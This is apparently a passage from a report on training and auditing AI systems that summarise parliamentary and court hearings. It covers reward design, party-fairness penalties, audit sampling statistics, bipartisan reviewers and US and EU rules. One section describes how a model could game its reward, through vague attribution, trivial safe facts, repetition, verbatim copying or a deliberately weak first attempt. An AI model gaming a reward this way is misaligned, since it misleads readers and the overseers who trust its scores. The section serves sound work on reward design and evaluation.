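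*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents CANOE, a method that trains models with GRPO. GPT-4o wrote 10,000 question-and-answer items from facts in the database Wikidata, so software could mark the model's answers. Some passages contradicted common knowledge, and the model had to answer from the passage anyway. Similarly, a summariser must report a witness's wrong date as the witness gave it.

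In CANOE, the model had to write a long answer and then a short one. It earned one point if the short answer was right, another if a model that saw only the long answer could still work out the short one, and a third for using the right format. After training, the share of Llama 3 8B's news summaries in which an automatic checker found every statement supported rose from 64.2% to 74.4%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same items lowered it to 62.2%. CANOE also raised the average over 11 tests from 47.7% to 70.3%. It didn't use proceedings, but practice on short questions improved summaries, which is encouraging. A version for hearings could test whether a model that has only the summary can answer a question such as "Who opposed limiters on city buses?"

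*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared all three training methods on one 8-billion-parameter model. The model answered open-ended questions, and the checker looked for support on the web instead of in a source document.

| Training | Correct claims | Correct claims per answer | Answers preferred to the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
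| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO and GRPO produced almost the same precision, but the judge rated the DPO model's answers much lower, a difference that precision alone would not have shown. The study had no human validation because checking long answers by hand costs too much.

Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computing power. Chen and colleagues cut the checking time from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds, but used 32 high-end processors for the checker alone. A checker for hearings could skip the web searches, though it would have to process long testimony.

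The only example here that involves proceedings comes from the AutoMin competition. Its one entry for writing minutes in 2025 used reinforcement learning to reward small, older models for including only names, places and other entities that matched the source. On European Parliament sessions, the best version scored 2.96 out of 5 for covering the main topics, while GPT-4 with a one-sentence prompt scored 4.78. The size of this gap is doubtful because GPT-4 was also the judge, and Shinde and colleagues found that its coverage scores hardly correlated with human ratings on another set of meetings. The reward was also unsuitable for attribution, since a summary that swaps Ms Bram and Mr Teale contains the same names as a correct one and would probably earn the same reward.

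### Choosing the reward

Suppose speakers at a hearing take 20 main positions. A longer summary makes ten claims, nine of them correct, and covers nine positions. A shorter one makes three claims, all correct, and covers three positions.

| | Longer summary | Shorter summary |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 9/10 = 0.90 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| Recall | 9/20 = 0.45 | 3/20 = 0.15 |
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

A reward based on precision alone would favour the shorter summary and teach the model to say little. F1 strongly favours the longer one, which is more useful to anyone who wants to know what happened.

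Penalties can reverse that preference again. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a model to condense an AI agent's history. Another model tries to reconstruct hidden parts of the history from the summary, much as Cunningham and colleagues reconstruct speeches to score summaries of debates. The reward is precision plus recall, minus a penalty for length:

> reward = precision + recall − λ × (length / maximum length)

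If the longer summary of the hearing fills the whole space and the shorter one fills 30% of it, their rewards are 1.35 − λ and 1.15 − 0.3λ, so the shorter one gets the higher reward whenever λ is above about 0.29. A fixed word limit is safer, since most legislatures already know how long they want a summary to be.

F1 also does not account for how serious an error is. The longer summary still scores 0.60 even if its one mistake reverses Dr Orsak's position on city buses. A developer could apply an extra deduction for serious errors, but a deduction of more than 0.34 would again give the shorter summary the higher score. The model might then learn to avoid the disputed questions that readers most need to know about.

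### How a model could game the reward

Training reinforces whatever scores well, so a model can learn to exploit a reward without understanding it. One obvious way is to attribute claims vaguely. Suppose the longer summary replaces its wrong claim with "some members had concerns". If the checker counts only claims with a named speaker, precision rises to 100% and F1 to 0.62, although the reader has learned nothing new. For research reports, *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives zero for recall to a factual claim that needs a citation but lacks one. Similarly, a contested statement in a hearing summary could count as a failed claim if it has no named speaker, unless the transcript doesn't identify the speaker.

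A model could also stick to safe speakers and facts, such as the chair's welcome and the title of the bill. Chen and colleagues saw something similar. Rewarding precision alone raised it to 69.7%, but the judge preferred only 43.5% of the answers to the original model's. Adding a reward for more correct facts raised precision to 74.5% but lowered the preference rate to 36.9%. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes, an immigration lawyer, wrote one sentence about him and then a long list of correct facts about immigration law. A fixed list of main positions prevents this in a hearing, because the chair's welcome isn't on it.

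Rewards that include recall can also be gamed. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model rewarded for matching human criticisms learned to produce far too many criticisms. When the researchers switched the reward to F1, the model eventually began repeating the same criticism. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes requiring each part of an answer to be necessary as well as correct. A reward for hearing summaries could count each position once and treat repetitions as failed claims.

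A model can also take a shortcut by copying the source. When Si and colleagues used GRPO without the reward for long answers, the model copied pieces of the source instead of writing proper sentences. Its score for writing quality was 23.5, compared with 79.7 for the full method. A summary of a hearing could consist entirely of verbatim quotations, with perfect attribution, and still be poor. *GenProve* (2026) rewards a model for labelling each sentence as quotation, compression or inference and linking it to its source. With such labels, a developer could limit the share of quotations and check each quotation by exact search.

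*FineRef* (2026) rewards a model for recognising mistakes in its citations and for improving on its first attempt. Rewarding improvement alone could encourage a model to make its first attempt deliberately poor. *FineRef* also rewards the quality of the first attempt, which reduces that incentive.

The hardest errors to deal with are those the checker misses, and judge models miss some kinds of error more often than others. Suppose a model makes 50 wrong-speaker errors and 50 stance reversals, and the checker catches 90% of the wrong-speaker errors but only half of the reversals. If training removes every error the checker catches, 30 remain, and 25 of them are reversals. The model would then get a perfect score from the checker. Reversals might even increase, since training doesn't penalize the ones the checker misses.

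Developers should therefore test the trained model with a checker that wasn't used in training and with people who know the record. Chen and colleagues used different models as checkers in training and testing, which helps, but both used the same checking procedure and could miss the same errors.

### Whether to penalise party gaps

A reward averaged over all positions can rise while one party's members are still reported poorly. Asking for equal attention did little to improve the European Parliament summaries, so making equal treatment part of the training target is an appealing option.

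The nearest experiment is in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025). Its method, FairPO, summarises a set of documents three times: once in full, once without some documents from the over-represented group, and once without some from the under-represented group. It then pairs the most balanced summary, as the preferred one, with the least balanced, as the rejected one. FairPO gives more weight to pairs that would correct an imbalance across the whole collection.

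One of their datasets contained tweets labelled left, centre or right. The table shows the imbalance across this collection, where 0 means none.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | FairPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Mistral | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Ordinary DPO, with pairs chosen for balance, did better than FairPO on two of the three models. FairPO did better overall only when the results included product reviews and another set of tweets. An automatic judge found no loss of quality. So preference training can reduce a political imbalance, but the evidence for FairPO's more elaborate weighting is weaker on political text. Li and colleagues measured coverage but did not test whether the summaries attributed opinions to the right people.

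For hearings, the simplest penalty would subtract the difference between the parties' recall, multiplied by a weight γ:

> reward = F1 − γ × recall gap

Subtracting γ times the gap in recall between parties from F1 could reward a model for withholding information. Suppose each party has ten main positions, and an error-free summary reports eight from the Coast Party and four from the Plains Party. F1 is 0.75 and the gap is 0.40, so with γ at 0.5 the reward is 0.55. If the model drops four Coast positions, F1 falls to 0.57 but the gap disappears, so the reward rises to 0.57.

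A lopsided record causes a different problem. Suppose 19 of the 20 main positions come from one party and a single objection comes from the other. If a summary with room for ten positions includes the objection, recall is 9/19 (47%) for the larger group and 100% for the smaller. If it leaves the objection out, recall is 10/19 (53%) and 0%. The gap is 53 points either way, so the penalty gives the model no reason to include the objection.

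Adding a bonus for the recall of the worse-reported party avoids both problems:

> reward = F1 + γ × lower recall

With γ still at 0.5, the fuller summary of the evenly divided hearing now scores 0.95 and the emptier one 0.77. In the lopsided hearing, including the objection raises the lower recall from 0% to 47%. But this formula can lead a summary to exaggerate a small minority. In a summary with room for only three positions, the lone objection would take up a third of the space, and readers might think the committee was closely divided. The summary would have to make clear that only one person objected. If a party took no position, the software should leave that party out of the calculation, or the model would have an incentive to invent a position for it.

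Equal recall is only one standard of fairness, and a developer who trains a model to meet it makes a political choice that users can't see. The developer should publish the formula and its weight in training.

A less intrusive option is a reward that averages recall over speakers and doesn't use party labels. A witness who speaks for five minutes then counts as much as a minister who speaks for an hour. This could reduce a party gap that comes from speaking order or length. A developer could train with this reward first, then compare recall across parties on hearings the model hasn't seen, and add the bonus for the worse-reported party only if a gap remains.

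## Auditing a summarising system in use

A developer's test shows how a model performs on the developer's material. A parliament, court service or newsroom needs to know how often its own summaries are wrong, given its own transcripts, prompts and editors. An audit to find out has seven steps:

1. Write down what the audit will measure and what counts as a pass.
2. Draw a sample of proceedings by type, and of claims by side.
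3. Check each attributed claim against the named speaker's words in the record.
4. Grade the severity of each error.
5. Compare the parties or sides.
6. Publish the results.
7. Repeat the audit whenever the model or anything else in the system changes.

### Setting the pass mark

The plan should set the rule for splitting sentences into claims, the severity levels and the thresholds before anyone checks a claim. A parliament might require, for example, that fewer than 2% of the attributed claims in its published committee summaries are wrong. It would need separate thresholds for serious errors, recall and the gap between parties.

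A sample without errors doesn't prove that the system makes none. If the true error rate is p, the chance that 300 independent claims are all correct is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

> (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If an audit finds no errors in 300 claims, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. With no errors, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of claims checked. The limit rises with each error found.

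| Errors in 300 claims | Observed rate | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |

The parliament should compare its 2% threshold with the last column, so a system with two errors in 300 claims would fail. With a sample that small, even a good system with a true error rate of 1% would pass only about one time in five. With 1,500 claims, the limit stays under 2% for up to 20 errors, and the same system would pass about nine times in ten.

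The calculation assumes that claims are independent, but claims from the same hearing are correlated. With the correlation of 0.05 used in the skew test, 20 claims from each of 15 hearings give only as much information as about 154 independent claims, and a sample with no errors is consistent with a true error rate of up to 1.9%. Taking three claims from each of 100 hearings brings that limit back down to about 1.1%.

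### Drawing the sample

The auditor should list all the summaries from a fixed period and group them by type, such as plenary debates, hearings with witnesses and hearings with remote witnesses. Summaries of automatic transcripts need their own group, because the transcripts' speaker labels can be wrong. Within each group, the auditor picks summaries at random and then takes equal numbers of claims from each side. The vendor should have no say in the choice, and the staff who edit summaries shouldn't know in advance which ones the auditor will pick.

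Random samples are poor at finding rare errors. Say a parliament's summaries contain 10,000 attributed claims in a year, and ten of them are grave errors, such as a reversed position on the bill under debate. A random sample of 300 claims has a 26% chance of including at least one of the ten.

Grave errors are more likely in claims about votes, short answers to leading questions, members who broke with their party, reports of what somebody else said, and speakers who share a surname, so an auditor can check these first. If a year's summaries contain ten grave errors, and eight of them are among 1,000 claims of these kinds, a random sample of 300 of those claims has a 94% chance of including at least one grave error.

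The targeted sample overstates the general error rate, so the auditor has to weight it. Suppose that 6 of the 300 targeted claims (2%) contain serious or grave errors, as does 1 of 300 drawn from the other 9,000 (0.33%). Pooling the two samples would give 7 out of 600, or 1.2%. The correct estimate multiplies each rate by the size of its group:

> (1,000 × 2% + 9,000 × 0.33%) / 10,000 = 0.5%

### Combining a judge model with human checks

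A judge model can screen a set of claims too large for people to check, such as 10,000. The auditor then has people check a random sample of the claims the model flagged and another of the claims it passed.

| Judge model's verdict | Claims | Checked by people | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 200 | 90 (45%) | 360 |
| Passed | 9,200 | 400 | 4 (1%) | 92 |
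| All | 10,000 | 600 | 94 | 452 (4.5%) |

Checking both flagged and unflagged claims corrects for the judge model's false alarms and misses, without relying on its error rates from older hearings. Using the share of flagged claims as the error rate would give 8%, which is too high because it includes false alarms. Counting only the errors among flagged claims would give 3.6%, which is too low because the judge model missed about one error in five.

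Most of the uncertainty comes from the passed claims. Four errors in 400 would be consistent with between about 25 and 235 errors among all 9,200. Extra human checking is therefore more useful on passed claims than on flagged ones. If the audit will compare parties, people should check each party's passed claims separately.

### Reviewers from different parties

The people who check the claims have political views too. *Whose truth is it anyway*, a preregistered experiment in the Netherlands with a close replication in the United States, found that annotators' ideology and political knowledge can affect how they judge political stances. Its abstract also cautions that researchers often confuse bias with valid disagreement.

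A parliament can ask government and opposition groups to nominate one reviewer each. A court service could pair a lawyer who usually acts for claimants with one who usually acts for defendants. Nobody should review a hearing in which they or their employer took part. Each reviewer judges every claim independently, with speakers' names replaced by codes, and copies out the words in the record on which they based their judgement.

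Using both reviewers prevents a false finding of skew. Suppose they check 300 claims about each of two parties.

| | Errors about Coast speakers | Errors about Plains speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers call it an error | 18 | 16 |
| Only the Coast reviewer does | 12 | 2 |
| Only the Plains reviewer does | 2 | 12 |

The Coast reviewer judges 10% of the summaries' claims about Coast speakers to be wrong, and 6% of those about Plains speakers. The Plains reviewer's figures are 6.7% and 9.3%. Each reviewer alone would report a skew against their own side. They agree on errors in 6.0% of claims about Coast speakers and 5.3% of those about Plains speakers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

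The reviewers should first go through the 28 disputed claims together, since a reviewer may have missed a passage. Someone both sides accepted beforehand, such as a retired Hansard editor, then rules on the rest without knowing who took which view. If the record supports both readings, the auditor should mark the claim as disputed and publish the error rate with and without it. Voting is a bad way to settle these cases, because the side with more reviewers would win.

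Perfect agreement between graders is unrealistic. The documentation for *political-neutrality-eval*, Anthropic's public test of even-handedness, reports 85% agreement in a comparison with human graders, lower than the agreement among its model graders. The models' greater consistency doesn't make them more accurate, since they may make the same mistakes.

Reviewers find it harder to agree on how serious an error is than on whether there is one. One solution is to show them two errors at a time and ask which would mislead a reader more, instead of asking them to grade each error. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study of perceived slant used 180,126 pairwise judgments, according to the Hoover Institution. An audit with 50 errors would need only a few hundred.

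### Publishing and repeating

A published audit should give the number of claims behind every percentage, the observed error rate and the highest plausible one, and the raw and adjusted gaps between parties. It should also list each serious or grave error next to the passage it misreports, so readers can judge the grading. For closed hearings, the auditor can publish the counts and show the passages only to people with access.

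An audit result applies only to the system tested, so a new model, prompt, speech recogniser or editing routine requires another audit. This can start small, with the operator keeping about 50 transcripts, running the old and new versions on all of them, and having people check the claims that differ. The operator should also add new hearings each time, because developers who keep tuning a system on the same 50 transcripts will eventually make it better on those than on others.

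Operators need to know when a vendor changes the model. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the June 2026 draft of a US federal contract clause would have required 30 days' written notice before planned material changes. A parliament could copy that term into its own contracts.

### What to log

An auditor can trace an error only if the operator has kept everything that went into the summary:

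- the recording and the exact version of the transcript, with its speaker labels
- the full prompt, including standing instructions, and the settings
- the exact model version and the date of the run
- any intermediate outputs and the judge model's verdicts
- the first draft, each human edit with the editor's name and the time, and the published text

The transcript version matters because editors correct official records after publication, so a claim that looks invented today may match the draft the model received. People also make labelling errors. In the IPU's *Use cases for AI in parliaments*, the Canadian House of Commons warns that when staff enter speaker data incorrectly, small portions of content can be attached to the wrong segment of a meeting.

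With drafts and edits on file, the auditor can calculate separate error rates for the model's drafts and the published summaries. If 4.5% of claims are wrong in the drafts and 1.5% in the published summaries, the editors are removing two-thirds of the errors. A manager who wants to save money by publishing the drafts directly would then know to expect three times as many errors.

### Corrections for misquoted speakers

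Suppose a published summary says that Dr Orsak, the witness in the invented hearing on speed limiters, supported limiters on city buses. She had opposed them. She needs an address to write to, a deadline for the reply and someone to decide who didn't edit the summary. A workable procedure has five parts:

1. Dr Orsak, or anyone else, identifies the sentence. She shouldn't have to find the passage in the transcript herself.
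2. If the error looks serious, the operator marks the sentence as disputed the same day.
3. A reviewer compares it with the official record and, if she disputes the record too, with the recording.
4. The operator corrects the sentence and adds a dated note that gives the old wording and the new. It sends the note to everyone who received the summary.
5. Staff search other summaries for the same mistake, since a wrong name in a transcript can spread to several articles.

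The speaker is entitled to an accurate report of what she said, but not an improved one. If she now regrets her answer, the summary can link to a later statement without changing the account of the hearing.

Complaints can't replace the random sample. Ministers have staff who read the coverage, while a bus driver who testified once may never see the summary. A party that organises its members to complain will also appear to suffer more errors. The auditor should report complaints separately and check how many of the errors in the random sample had prompted a complaint.

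### What a notice achieves

The notice above Citizen Portal's AI-written articles warns about mistakes, refers readers to the video and offers a link for reporting errors. That is better than the line Harrison quotes from the bottom of many chatbots, that the AI "can make mistakes".

But the same notice appears on accurate and inaccurate articles, including the one that mentions "Dr. Don Fritz", so it doesn't help readers tell them apart. Checking is also harder than the notice implies, because the page advertises full videos and transcripts as a benefit of membership.

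A general warning about mistakes probably does little to protect readers' memories. Labelling the summaries as AI-written made no difference in the eyewitness experiment by Sim, Eiger and Kohno, though that label didn't warn readers about mistakes. A warning also does nothing for a speaker whose meaning the summary has reversed.

A more useful notice would be specific: "Nobody has checked this summary. In our last audit, about 4 in 100 statements were wrong or credited to the wrong person. Speaker names after 2 p.m. come from software." Readers would then know how much to trust the summary and where to be careful.

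### Guidance for parliaments

None of the main rules and guidelines on AI in parliaments, US federal purchasing or European courts and elections requires anyone to test attribution in summaries. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's guidance comes closest, but it is voluntary.

The IPU's *Guidelines for AI in parliaments* (2024), which parliamentary staff helped to write, recommend small pilot projects, robust human oversight, transparency and accountability. Under a related IPU checklist, parliaments should set rules for disclosing AI use in legislative work. These principles support an audit but do not specify what it should measure.

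IPU's *AI transcription in parliaments* (2025) describes how editors check the draft transcript against the audio and verify that the software has identified speakers correctly. A senior editor then reviews the final text and ensures that "all speakers are properly attributed". The guide calls speaker identification the most complex technical challenge and describes three approaches. Staff in Canada and Estonia record who is speaking, Bahrain and Brazil train software on members' voices, and in a hybrid approach, software separates the voices and people name them.

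The guide covers transcripts, not the summaries made from them. The check it describes corrects errors in each document but gives no error rate unless someone counts them. A parliament that follows the guide could extend the senior editor's review to summaries and record the results.

### US federal purchasing rules

In response to Executive Order 14319, the order against "woke AI", the White House budget director issued the memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum explains how executive agencies must apply the order's two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, when they buy language models. It doesn't bind Congress or the courts, and it lapses in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

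Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics, and for features that make a model cite its sources. The memorandum doesn't mention attribution to speakers. The closest passage is a footnote about a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, where truth-seeking is expected to matter more than neutrality, whereas both would matter in a summary of a hearing.

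The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages many federal contracts, has since softened its own version. Its June draft barred contractors from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model through training data, system prompts or other settings. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other organisations called the draft's "unbiased AI" requirements ill-defined and asked the GSA to remove them. The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause drops most of that language and asks for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), it applies where a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying, and a formal rulemaking will follow.

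The government can run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "other factors determined by the Government", so an agency could test attribution, although it doesn't have to. Contractors must also report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias or makes outputs less truthful. This duty leaves a gap for summaries, because a vendor that never measures attribution is unlikely to notice when it gets worse.

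### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), a briefing from EPD, a network of democracy organisations, explains that high-risk systems also include those intended to influence elections.

In its published examples, the European Commission classes software that transcribes court hearings and separates the speakers as not high-risk, even though its mistakes may affect people's rights. A tool that finds where a transcript mentions a topic is not high-risk either. But the Commission says the answer "could be different" if AI goes on to summarise or select the key arguments for a judge's decision. A system that summarises testimony for a judge could therefore be high-risk, while the transcription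 software would not be, even if it put the wrong name in the transcript.

A neutral summary of a parliamentary debate is probably outside the election category. The Commission excludes a system that monitors politicians' legislative proposals, because its purpose is to inform. The Commission does include applications that recommend parties or candidates to voters. If such an application drew on AI summaries of members' speeches, a summary that reversed a member's stance could lead it to recommend the wrong candidate.

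These examples are not definitive. The Commission published its draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), and EPD still described them as a draft in September. As datalawgy points out in *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, they are non-binding and don't explain how to comply with the duties. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

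A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for both categories until 2 December 2027. They include keeping logs, allowing human oversight and achieving an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act doesn't specify accuracy of attribution. Technical standards could fill in that detail. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others are still in development, so courts and parliaments have time to ask for a test of whether summaries attribute statements to the right people.
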